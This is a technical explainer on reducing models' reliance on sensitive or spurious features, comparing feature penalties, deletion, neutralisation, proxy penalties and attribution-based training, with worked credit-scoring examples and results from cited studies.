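
The mean squared error rises by $(1-\rho^2)(\beta_z - w_z)^2$. The table uses $\beta_x = 0.5$, $\beta_z = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.8$. Its fourth column is the slope of the predictions on $z$, which is how much the average prediction rises when $z$ rises by one standard deviation and $x$ changes with it as it does in the data.

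| Method | Weight on x | Weight on z | Slope of predictions on z | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.646 | 0.0081 |
| Deletion | 0.74 | 0 | 0.592 | 0.0324 |
| Train with z, then hold it at its mean | 0.50 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.0900 |

Deletion removes all the reliance on $z$ but only 15% of the slope, because 0.24 of the lost weight moves to $x$. Accuracy falls by 0.36 × 0.3² = 0.0324, because $x$ cannot replace 36% of the variance of $z$.

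If the features were uncorrelated, none of the deleted feature's weight would move to the other, and deletion would worsen performance by the full 0.09. With a perfect correlation, all of the weight would move and performance would not change, but neither would any prediction. A developer who finds that removing a sensitive feature did not hurt performance should therefore check whether it changed the predictions.

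Neutralising leaves $x$ with the weight of 0.50 it had alongside $z$. The remaining slope of 0.40 comes entirely from $x$'s own effect. Neutralising reduces accuracy more because nothing replaces $z$.

An even stronger step is to subtract from $x$ everything that $z$ predicts about it, leaving $x - 0.8z$. *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling* (Aliverti, Lum and colleagues, 2018) does this for many features at once, so that a linear model's predictions have no correlation with $z$. In the example, the slope falls to zero and the error rises by 0.49, out of the 0.58 of variance that the two features can explain together. The prediction becomes $0.5x - 0.4z$, so if $x$ were income and $z$ were race, two applicants with the same income but different races would get different scores.

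This adjustment makes more sense for nuisances such as scanner type. Aliverti and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that learned to recognise the imaging equipment used by hospitals with more cases. They warn that the adjustment can also discard useful information, for example if hospitals with the same equipment treat similar patients. They add that a non-linear model may still recover $z$ from the adjusted data.

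### Which method suits which reason

If the law bans $z$ as an input, the penalised model does not comply, because its weight of 0.15 on $z$ still gives different predictions for two people with the same $x$ but different $z$. Deleting $z$ complies, and no other linear model that ignores $z$ is more accurate. But someone who objects to proxies as well as to $z$ may prefer the neutralised model, where the weight on $x$ does not increase when $z$ is removed. A penalty suits a feature that people would accept as a minor factor, as the bank decided for postcode.

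If the only problem with $z$ is that it is hard to understand, the transfer to $x$ is the intended result. The bank would want income to take over from the engineered score, and neutralising the score would reduce accuracy for no benefit.

Whether to delete or neutralise a shortcut depends on why $z$ predicts the label. If $z$ is the form series from the branch with reliable customers, those customers will still be reliable when the forms change, so $z$ should be deleted to let $x$ take over as much of the prediction as it can. If instead the branch's customers were ordinary and its staff recorded late payments as on time, the 0.3 is an error in the labels, and $x$ should take on none of it. Measured against the correct labels, deleting $z$ adds an error of 0.24² = 0.058, while neutralising it adds none.

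### Neutralising a feature after training

Žliobaitė (2017), in a position paper also titled *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, illustrates the method with an invented society where monthly salary is 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. A data scientist who fits a model to ten people's salaries without the ethnicity column gets 602 + 128 × education. The immigrants in the data average 4 years of education and the others average 6.6, so part of the 500 deduction ends up in the weight on education.

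Fitting the model with ethnicity as an input recovers the true rule. Žliobaitė then replaces the ethnicity term with its average over the data, −250, which gives 750 + 100 × education. Someone with one year of schooling has a predicted salary of 850 under this rule and 730 under the rule fitted without ethnicity. The gap between the two groups' average predicted salaries is 760 with ethnicity in the model, 333 when the model is fitted without it, and 260 when the ethnicity term is replaced with its average.

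Choosing the constant also requires a judgement. Žliobaitė would use 0 if the natives' pay is right and −500 if the immigrants' pay is right, and suggests the average as a compromise. In lending, the choice would raise or lower every score by the same amount, so with a fixed threshold it would change how many people get a loan.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, extend the idea to models that are not simple sums. They run each applicant through the trained model with every possible value of $z$ and average the outputs, weighting each output by the share of the population with that value. If an applicant would have a 70% chance of approval as a man and 50% as a woman, and half the population are men, the applicant gets 60% whether they are a man or a woman.

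In their simulations, dropping $z$ raised the influence of a feature correlated with it, but averaging did not. They also tested the methods on COMPAS and two datasets on credit and income. Most rival methods produced smaller gaps between groups than averaging did, but those methods either used the sensitive attribute or changed the influence of features correlated with it, and they were often less accurate. The researchers had deleted the records of 500 Black defendants who did not reoffend from the COMPAS data to make the racial bias larger, so the COMPAS result doesn't describe the original data.

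In the two-feature case, banning $z$ and all its proxies would also remove $x$ and add 0.58 to the error, compared with 0.09 for neutralising. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, made a similar argument with data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers. Their method eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than a model without the contested variables.

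One difficulty is that the developer needs data on $z$ for training, which the law may restrict. Another is that the permitted feature may itself reflect discrimination. If employers underpay women, for example, holding sex at its average leaves women's low salaries in the data. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend correcting the salary figures first.

The third difficulty is that neutralising only works if the data can separate the effect of $x$ from that of $z$. In ordinary regression, a correlation of $\rho$ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and 50 at 0.99. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes an even worse case, the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of weights and may assign a weight of zero to either of two interchangeable features.

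### Penalising the proxies

Matloff and Zhang leave out the sensitive attribute and penalise the features related to it. In the two-feature case, this means deleting $z$ and shrinking the weight on $x$ to $0.74/(1+\lambda_x)$. With $\lambda_x = 0.48$ the weight is 0.50, the same as in the neutralised model. A lender without ethnicity data could therefore in principle reach the neutralised model, but it could not calculate the required penalty strength, $\rho\beta_z/\beta_x$, because that depends on $z$.

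Penalising $x$ while $z$ is still in the model can make the model rely more on $z$. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances*, trained a small neural network on 1,000 German credit cases and penalised the importance of gender. Gender became useless to the model, but other features, such as job, gained importance. They then also penalised every other feature in proportion to its correlation with gender, and the importance of age fell as they intended.

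The correlation between age and gender was only 0.16. With a correlation of 0.8, as in the two-feature case, and λ = 0.36 on $z$, the same rule puts a penalty of 0.288 on $x$. The weight on $x$ becomes 0.40 and the slope falls from 0.646 to 0.60, but the weight on $z$ almost doubles, from 0.15 to 0.28, because $z$ now partly replaces $x$. If the aim is to keep $z$ out of the decision, deleting it before penalising its proxies is safer.

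Matloff and Zhang's main test used 2000 US census data on 20,090 programmers and engineers in Silicon Valley. The model predicted income without using gender, and they applied the penalty to occupation. About 17% of the men and 6% of the women worked in the best-paid of the six occupations. They measured fairness as the squared correlation between predicted income and the probability of being a woman, which they estimated from the other features.

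| Penalty on occupation (d²) | Average error in dollars | Squared correlation with gender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,631 | 0.22 |
| 625 | 25,524 | 0.21 |
| 5,625 | 25,576 | 0.18 |
| 15,625 | 25,671 | 0.15 |

The strongest penalty cut the squared correlation by about a third and raised the average error by only 40 dollars. A moderate penalty even reduced the error, probably because shrinking a weight also removes some of the noise in its estimate. But most of the correlation remained, and the researchers suggest penalising more features.

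The same idea works in models without weights. Matloff and Zhang applied it to a random forest, which combines many decision trees, by making the trees less likely to split on the suspect features. On COMPAS, they did this for four features related to race, including the number of prior offences. At the strongest setting, the squared correlation with race fell from 0.31 to 0.22, and the error rate rose from 21.5% to 22.0%.

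### Choosing the penalty strength

Before choosing λ, the bank should standardise its features, because a squared weight depends on the feature's units. If the bank records income in single dollars instead of thousands, the weight becomes 1,000 times smaller and the penalty a million times smaller, although the model is the same. The bank should also check whether its software sums or averages the errors. Matloff and Zhang sum them, so their $d^2$ equals λ times the number of people in the training data. Their strongest census penalty, a $d^2$ of 15,625, corresponds to a λ of about 0.8.

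Accuracy alone would usually favour little or no penalty, so the bank needs the limits that it wrote down beforehand. For a cap $c$ on the weight of $z$, the two-feature formula gives the smallest sufficient penalty:

$$\lambda = (1-\rho^2)\left(\frac{\beta_z}{c} - 1\right)$$

To cut postcode from 0.6 to 0.1, the bank must divide its weight by six, which requires a λ of $5(1-\rho^2)$, or 1.8 when the correlation is 0.8. In the table's example, this λ gives weights of 0.70 and 0.05, a slope of 0.61 and an added error of 0.0225. A real model has more features, so the bank would use the formula as a starting point and then fit the model with a range of λ values around it.

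Fitting the model at several penalties also shows where a larger penalty brings little further benefit. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) tests six penalties from 0 to 2 on Adult, a census dataset for predicting high incomes. The penalty applies to the covariance between scores and group membership, not to a single weight. In logistic regression, the gap between groups fell by 41% and accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, with most of the improvement coming before the largest penalty. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), a penalty of 0.3 on COMPAS reduced the gap from 0.171 to 0.132, while accuracy fell from 0.681 to 0.678, a difference smaller than the reported spread between runs.

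Such curves can also turn sharply. Matloff and Zhang predicted mortgage refusals in Boston from the 25 most similar past applications, and gave less weight to the loan-to-value ratio when measuring similarity. Reducing its weight to 20% roughly halved the squared correlation with race, from 0.060 to 0.031, and raised the error rate from 9.5% to 11.9%. That is 24 more errors per 1,000 applications, though they describe it as little impact. At 10% the error rate jumped to 24.6%, and the correlation was no lower. A random forest on the same data lost no accuracy when they cut the feature's weight to 30%, so a λ or deweighting factor chosen for one kind of model can't be carried over to another.

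For every value it tries, the bank should record the following:

- the weights of all the features, not just the penalised one, since they show where the weight went
- the error on applicants the model did not train on, and the number of decisions that changed
- the slope of the predictions on the disfavoured feature, or the gap between groups, where the law allows the bank to hold the data
- the weights from a second fit that includes the sensitive attribute

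The second fit is a test for proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a 2023 draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator that compares a model's coefficients with and without the protected attribute. A shift in a variable's coefficient counts as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. In the two-feature case, the weight on $x$ would shift from 0.74 to 0.50 when $z$ was added back.

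The bank should repeat each fit on many random splits of its data and record the spread as well. Matloff and Zhang averaged 500 splits for the census test, and the average errors for the best and worst penalties differ by less than 150 dollars, so a single split could have ranked the penalties differently. Once the bank has picked a λ, it should report the error on a separate set of applicants not used to choose it, because the lowest error among several is usually a little too low by chance.

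## Penalising attributions and changing the training data

Each feature in the bank's loan rule has one weight, so the bank can reduce the influence of postcode by shrinking that weight. This also works for text if the model adds up word weights. Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, describe a film-review classifier with a weight of 0.874 on "Spielberg" and 0.576 on "interesting". With a heavy penalty on words marked as spurious and a light one on words that make a review positive, the weight on "Spielberg" fell to 0.290 and the weight on "interesting" rose to 0.712.

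A neural network has no such number to shrink. If its first layer has 50 units, every pixel has 50 weights in that layer alone, and their effect depends on the later layers and on the other pixels. The same pixel can also belong to the object in one image and the background in another. The developer can instead compute an attribution for a pixel in a particular image and use it as $R$ in the feature penalty.

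### The gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues pioneered this approach with the input gradient. Their method starts with a table of markings, $A$, which has a row for each training image and a column for each pixel. An entry is 1 if the pixel should not matter for that image and 0 otherwise. For the digit images with a grey patch in one corner, each row has sixteen 1s, covering the four-by-four patch, and 768 zeros. An image that nobody has marked gets a row of zeros, so the penalty ignores it. The full loss is

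$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 + \mu\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. The first term is the usual prediction error. The second sums the squared slopes of the log probabilities with respect to each marked pixel. The third is an ordinary penalty on large weights, with $\mu$ set to 0.0001.

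The logarithm matters because the slope of a probability is close to zero when the network is confident. Suppose a network with two classes gives one of them a probability $p$ of 0.99, and its raw score, before conversion to a probability, has a slope of 2 at a patch pixel. The probability then has a slope of $2p(1-p)$, or 0.02, which squares to 0.0004. The summed log probabilities have a slope of $2(1-2p)$, or −1.96, which squares to 3.84. A penalty on the probability would therefore barely penalise the network for relying on this pixel. Ross and colleagues found that the logarithmic version worked better when they tried both.

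In the training images, the patch's shade was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so a 3 had a shade of 180 and a 7 had a shade of 80. On test images with random shades, marking the patches raised accuracy from 55% to about 96%, as high as it was without patches.

A second test used tables of numbers. The researchers joined four flower measurements to 30 tumour measurements, so that either set could predict the label. An ordinary network was right 92% of the time, but only 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test data. When they penalised the network for relying on the flower measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

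The method works when only some of the images are marked. The researchers had to mark about 1,000 of the five-by-five colour images from the first section, or 5% of the data, to move the network from the corner rule to the other rule. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough.

They also proposed a way to start without any markings. The developer trains a network, marks the pixels where its gradients are largest, and trains another network that is penalised for relying on those pixels. After several rounds, an expert picks the network that makes its predictions for the best reasons. On the patched digits, one round was enough to recover normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks had started using the patches again. Ross (2018) adds in his thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, that the markings can eventually cover the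 whole input, after which new networks stop differing from one another.

### What later methods changed

A gradient describes the output only near the training images. Suppose a network answers "3" whenever the patch is lighter than 130 and "7" whenever it is darker. The gradient is zero at 80 and at 180, so the penalty is too, although the patch alone decides the answer. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show mathematically in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a gradient penalty prevents this reliance on the patch only if the network is very smooth, meaning its output cannot change abruptly. Making a network that smooth can reduce its accuracy.

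Integrated gradients address the problem by averaging the slope along a path from a reference input to the real one, which would detect the jump at 130. However, the developer has to choose the reference. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), Erion and colleagues removed that choice with expected gradients, which average over many references taken from the training data. Each training batch gives a rough estimate of this average, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

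Some features have no location that a person could mark. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. The coloured pixels also form the digit, so marking them would hide its shape as well. Their penalty uses contextual decomposition, which splits the network's output, layer by layer, into the part due to a chosen group of pixels and the rest. They penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Test accuracy rose to 31%, compared with 0.2% for the gradient penalty and 10% (chance level) for expected gradients. As the researchers point out, converting the images to greyscale would have solved the problem.

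On the patched digits, all three penalties reached between 97% and 99% accuracy. Contextual decomposition also worked on text. The researchers altered film reviews so that "he" appeared only in negative ones and "she" only in positive ones. On unaltered test sentences containing those words, the penalty raised accuracy from 64% to 78%.

Other methods penalise heatmaps computed from a network's later layers, where each cell covers a larger part of the image. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues penalised heatmap activity outside the marked region. MEGL, a 2024 method, instead trains the whole heatmap to match the mask, which both penalises activity on the background and rewards it on the object.

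The markings can also come from another model. In *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), the researchers hide random words and have a large language model estimate the probability of the right label. They calculate a score for each word from the changes in that probability, then train a small model to match those scores. This saves human effort, but it replaces a person's judgement about which words are relevant with the large model's scores.

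All these methods assume that the attribution is faithful, as *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) states for its own training signal. Penalising internal representations instead does not remove the difficulty. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers penalised the internal direction that carried a shortcut, and the network rebuilt the shortcut in other directions.

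### Penalising only off-target evidence

A gradient penalty pushes down every marked pixel, whether or not the network relies on it much. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, first search for the parts of the image that support the answer, and penalise only those that lie outside the human mask. They divide each image into 50 regions and score a set of regions $S$ by

$$F(S) = p(y \mid \text{only } S) + 1 - p(y \mid \text{all but } S)$$

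where $p(y)$ is the probability of the correct class. The score is high if the regions are enough for the answer on their own and the network struggles without them. The search picks the region with the highest score, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. It stops after ten regions, or once the chosen ones give the correct class a probability above 0.8.

The loss then includes two terms. The *deviation loss* applies when the top region lies outside the mask, and equals that region's score. The *redundancy loss* applies to each later region outside the mask, and equals any increase that region made to the score. Both have a penalty strength of 0.5.

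Suppose the mask for a photograph of a boat covers the boat, and the highest-ranked region is water. The network gives "boat" a probability of 0.6 with only the water visible and 0.5 with the water hidden. The water's score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the penalty is half of that, 0.55. The hull comes next and adds no penalty because it is inside the mask. A piece of sky then raises the score from 1.5 to 1.6, which adds a penalty of 0.05. If the hull had come first, there would be no deviation loss, but the water would still add a penalty of half its contribution to the score.

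The method never penalises or rewards regions inside the mask. Chen and colleagues treat the mask as weak guidance that may leave out legitimate evidence, so they don't require the network to use all of the boat or to ignore everything else. The method penalises background only if the search selects it, only in images that the network classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75, and only at every tenth training step.

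They tested the method with three common image networks (CLIP, ViT and ResNet-101) on two photo datasets with object masks, Saliency-Bench and ImageNet-S (919 categories). In each cell below, the first number is accuracy and the second is how often the attributed region overlapped the mask. Both are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Data and network | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Heatmap penalty | MEGL | Chen and colleagues |
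|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 / 45.7 | 62.5 / 47.0 | 61.7 / 46.7 | 61.8 / 47.0 | 65.4 / 47.3 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 / 49.3 | 53.6 / 47.0 | 52.0 / 41.0 | 53.1 / 41.7 | 58.1 / 50.3 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet | 41.2 / 45.3 | 55.7 / 54.7 | 55.4 / 55.0 | 55.3 / 55.7 | 55.9 / 56.0 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 / 76.3 | 79.6 / 76.3 | 79.1 / 76.3 | 79.3 / 72.3 | 79.8 / 82.3 |
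| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 / 87.0 | 79.2 / 90.0 | 70.1 / 91.0 | 70.8 / 91.3 | 79.4 / 87.7 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet | 70.3 / 86.3 | 71.0 / 90.0 | 72.7 / 92.0 | 72.7 / 89.7 | 73.1 / 88.3 |

Chen and colleagues' method has the highest accuracy in every row, but some margins are tiny. With ResNet on Saliency-Bench, all four penalties raised accuracy by about 14 points and differed from one another by less than the spread between runs.

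A model whose heatmaps overlap more with the mask can be less accurate. With ViT on ImageNet-S, the heatmap penalty raised overlap from 0.87 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70, so a developer who looked only at the heatmaps would have chosen the less accurate network. On this dataset, the older methods also produced more overlap than Chen and colleagues' method with both ViT and ResNet. A separate test is needed to show whether more overlap means that a model relies less on the background.

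Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the deviation loss. It raised ResNet's accuracy on Saliency-Bench from 40.6% to 55.4%, and the redundancy loss added only half a percentage point. The redundancy loss mattered more with ViT, where it raised accuracy from 53.6% to 56.9%.

The researchers also trained an agent that operates a phone by looking at screenshots, using the target button as the mask. It clicked correctly in 89.2% of test tasks, compared with 84.6% after ordinary training. An agent rewarded only for correct clicks reached 87.7%, while its overlap with the target fell from 82% to 77%. These three success rates match whole numbers out of 65 tasks, so the best agent probably got 58 right and the ordinary one 55. With one training run per method, that difference could easily be due to chance.

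### Using the same markings to alter the data

A developer can also use the markings to change the training examples, without computing any attribution. There are several ways to do this:

- Hide the disfavoured part, for example by painting the background a uniform grey.
- Replace it with the same part of another example, such as the background of a different photograph.
- Add random noise to it, or search for the change that most harms the prediction and train on that.
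- Show the disfavoured part alone and train the network not to give a confident answer.

In the first three, the label stays the same, so the network learns to give the same answer whatever the disfavoured part contains. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats hiding the background and discouraging confidence when the object is missing as a separate family from penalties on attributions. Chen and colleagues' method is somewhere between the two, because lowering the water's score requires the network to become less confident when it sees only water and more confident when the water is hidden. In effect, the network trains on altered images, with the attribution determining what is altered.

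To find out whether the attribution adds anything, Chen and colleagues trained two controls with the same masks. One randomly replaced backgrounds with a uniform colour, and the other pasted each object onto the background of another photograph. These are the accuracies, again in per cent:

| Data and network | No masks | Background removed | Background swapped | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
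| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet | 41.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet | 70.3 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

Averaged over all six rows, the attribution method scores highest, with 68.6% against 67.6% and 67.4%. But it scores highest in only three of the rows, and the results differ between the two datasets. On Saliency-Bench, swapping backgrounds matches it almost exactly, with both averaging 59.8%, so the masks alone can account for the improvement. On ImageNet-S, both controls did slightly worse on average than training without masks, while the attribution method did better. The test photographs had their normal backgrounds, which may contain useful clues that a network trained on swapped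 backgrounds learns to ignore. Because the backgrounds were normal, these figures also cannot show which method would perform best if the backgrounds changed.

Heo and colleagues compared the two approaches on data where the shortcut no longer helped. In the first dataset, each image had a digit in one half and a colour in the other, and the colour gave away the answer in training but was misleading in the test. The second contained photographs of plant leaves, and the shortcut was the background. The third contained images of skin lesions, where about half the harmless ones had a coloured patch next to them and none of the cancers did. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

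| Training method | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise in the marked part | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Most harmful change to the marked part | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Most harmful change plus gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Searching for the most harmful change beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets. Random noise did worse, and a simple linear model shows why noise works poorly when the marked part is large. Suppose that $D$ disfavoured features each equal the true answer in training, and one good feature equals the answer plus an error with variance $1/K$. If the developer adds noise with variance 1 to every disfavoured feature, the good feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$, that is 0.91 for one disfavoured feature but only 0.10 for 90, because the noise averages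 out across them. In the digit images, where half the pixels gave away the answer, the two approaches worked far better together than either did alone.

The skin-lesion results also show that an average can hide opposite changes in accuracy. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 56% to 67%, but lowered it on cancers from 80% to 63%. The combined method reached 70% on both. Anyone using such a model would need to decide how many more missed cancers to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

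A simpler option is to leave out the affected examples. Rieger and colleagues trained a network on the same collection of skin images with the patched ones removed. On test images without patches, its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for ordinary training and 0.89 for their own penalty. The gradient penalty scored only 0.75, although memory limits restricted them to small batches and a narrow search for good settings. Leaving examples out works only if enough remain, as they did here because only about half the harmless images had a patch.

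### Choosing a route and its settings

The results support trying the simplest change to the data first and adding an attribution penalty where that fails. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Check whether a believable replacement exists for the disfavoured part. Greyscale images, swapped pronouns and new backgrounds are cheap to produce and need no attribution. The bank could copy each application and give the copy a postcode drawn at random from other applicants, although some copies would describe unlikely people.
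2. Use an attribution penalty if the replacements look artificial, or if removing the part also removes useful context, as may have happened on ImageNet-S. The gradient penalty is the simplest to program. A feature with no fixed location, such as colour, needs a method that can separate single pixels from groups.
3. Combine the two if the marked part is large and every piece of it predicts the label. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026), for example, masks the features it lists as spurious and also penalises their squared gradients.
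4. Delete a feature that the law bans as an input, as in a linear model, because neither route guarantees zero reliance.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising the penalty strength, λ, until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. A network that guesses among ten digits has an error of about 2.3 per image. If the squared slopes add up to 0.002 per image, a λ of 1,000 makes the penalty 2.0. That is close enough, since a λ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests. If λ is far too large, the prediction error has little effect on training and the network does no better than guessing.

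The developer can then try values of λ ten times smaller and larger, but should not use ordinary validation data to choose between them. If those data contain the same shortcut, a network that uses it will score better. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* selects λ by accuracy on images with the shortcut randomised. The scale of λ depends on the method. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000 and Chen and colleagues used 0.5, because their penalties measure different things.

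How often to apply the penalty depends mainly on how much it slows training. On the skin images, training took 2.3 times as long as usual with the gradient penalty and 4.9 times as long with the search for harmful changes. Many projects could accept either slowdown and apply the penalty at every step. Chen and colleagues' search is slower. Even when applied only at every tenth step, it made training take between 1.8 and 10.9 times as long, depending on the network and the data. They found that applying it more often improved accuracy up to a point, after which it disrupted learning of the main task.

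The interval and λ should be tuned together. A penalty with a strength of 0.5 applied every tenth step has an average strength of about 0.05 per step, so halving the interval roughly doubles the average unless the developer also halves λ. Before choosing an attribution penalty, the developer should train another model, using the same markings only to alter the training data. If that model does as well on examples with the shortcut broken, the attribution penalty is not worth the extra computation.

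## Checking whether the model changed or only its explanation

Suppose the bank replaces its loan rule with a neural network and penalises the network's gradient with respect to postcode. After training, the gradient is close to zero, but the bank doesn't know whether postcode still affects its decisions, because the penalty acted directly on the gradient and only indirectly on the network's reliance on postcode. Penalising a language model's written reasoning has the same weakness.

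Researchers call a person's marking of which parts of an input should justify the answer a *human rationale*. They call agreement between this marking and the model's attributions *plausibility*. An attribution penalty rewards plausibility, and a network can become more plausible without relying less on the disfavoured feature. This can happen in at least three ways:

- The output can be flat around each training example and still jump in between, as with the network that switched from "3" to "7" at a certain shade of the patch.
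- Many penalties use the share of attribution that falls on the approved part. If an image has 30 units of attribution on the object and 70 on a patch, the object's share is 30%. Raising the object's attribution to 105 makes its share 60%, although the patch still has 70.
- Some attributions cover only one layer. In a transformer, the type of network behind present language models, each layer mixes information between words. The top layer may attend to "brilliant" in a film review and still pick up information that a lower layer copied there from "Spielberg".

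### An experiment with planted shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel measured plausibility and behaviour separately in the same networks. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs, and the network had to classify the clothing as one of ten types. They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top-left corner, a background whose subject was paired with the type of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image.

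The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One set of 5,000 test images kept the same correlation. Another had randomly assigned shortcuts, which matched only 10% of the time. The researchers also made a version without any shortcut. They had pasted the clothing in themselves, so they knew its outline and used that as the human rationale. Careless marking therefore cannot explain the results.

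They trained two kinds of network, a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ordinary photographs. They added to each one of four training objectives from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a method for training models that answer questions about images.

| Objective | What the extra term penalises | How it uses the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Errors on a copy that shows only the clothing | Changes the training data |
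| Uncertainty | Confidence on a copy with the clothing hidden | Changes the training data |
| Invariance | Attribution outside the clothing | Constrains the attribution |
| Alignment | Mismatch between the attribution and the outline | Constrains the attribution |

They also trained networks with all four together. They tried five penalty strengths for each objective and ran each strength with five random starting points. The finished networks then went through four tests:

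1. Robustness: how accurate is the network when the shortcuts are random?
2. Reliance: does it do better with only the clothing visible or with only the shortcut visible?
3. Plausibility: what share of the attribution lies inside the outline?
4. Faithfulness: do the pixels with the highest attributions actually drive the prediction?

The ordinary networks had learned the shortcuts. As the correlation in training rose, they did better on test images with the same correlation and worse on those with random shortcuts.

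The two objectives that constrain attributions raised the share of attribution inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The sufficiency objective raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved plausibility less than the other two did. These accuracy gains are probably slightly too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each penalty strength by its accuracy on the same test images.

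Most of the improvement came where the shortcut was strong and the ordinary network relied on it most. Without a shortcut, no objective helped noticeably. Uncertainty rarely helped. The separate gains did not add up when all four objectives were used together, but the researchers reused the strengths chosen for each one alone, and a joint search might have done better. The transformer showed the same general pattern, with less room for improvement.

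The gain in plausibility also depended on the attribution method used to measure it. The two attribution objectives used the input gradient during training, and the researchers computed six kinds of attribution afterwards. The three based on gradients improved together, while the three that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes improved less, and less consistently. Hiding part of an image measures the model's reliance on it more directly, so this is what one would expect if the explanations had changed more than the behaviour.

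### Why the colour tint was hard to remove

Sufficiency works by removing the shortcut. If the shortcut is a square in the corner, the clothing-only copy doesn't contain it, and the network has to learn the shape of the coat. But a red tint also covers the coat, so the clothing-only copy is still red and the network can keep using the colour.

Attribution penalties have the same gap, because they allow any attribution inside the outline, and the tint covers that area too. Like the colour of the digits in the previous section, a tint has no location to mark, which Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues describe as a general limit of markings. On tinted images, Invariance and Alignment came closer to Sufficiency, but their gains were small and inconsistent. Giving each training image a random tint would directly target this shortcut.

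### Accuracy on the object and on the shortcut

For the reliance test, the researchers made two stripped-down versions of each image. One kept the clothing on a plain background. The other kept only the shortcut, which always matched the right answer. *Foreground preference* is the difference in accuracy between them:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{foreground only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

A positive value means that the network does better from the clothing than from the shortcut. These figures are invented:

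| Network | Clothing only | Shortcut only | Foreground preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55% | 80% | −25 points |
| Objective A | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| Objective B | 40% | 50% | −10 points |

Objective A did what the developer wanted. Objective B also improved the score, by 15 points, but only because its network lost even more accuracy on the shortcut than it lost on recognising clothing. Some of the real networks trained with Uncertainty changed this way, so a developer should always report the two accuracies next to the difference.

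In the experiment, Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, especially with the square and with strongly correlated backgrounds. But the test favours Sufficiency because both its training and the test use images of clothing against a plain background, so part of the gain may come from familiarity. Accuracy with random shortcuts doesn't have this problem, since those images have ordinary backgrounds.

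### Faithfulness is a separate result

To measure faithfulness, the researchers erased pixels 5% at a time, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest. If the attributions are faithful, the prediction changes early in the first case and late in the second. The score gives most weight to the early steps, with the tenth step counting about 17% as much as the first.

The faithfulness score often moved in the opposite direction to the others. When backgrounds matched the clothing 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference, but faithfulness fell for all six kinds of attribution. When the square matched the clothing 95% of the time, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think the attributions had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's reliance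 on it had increased.

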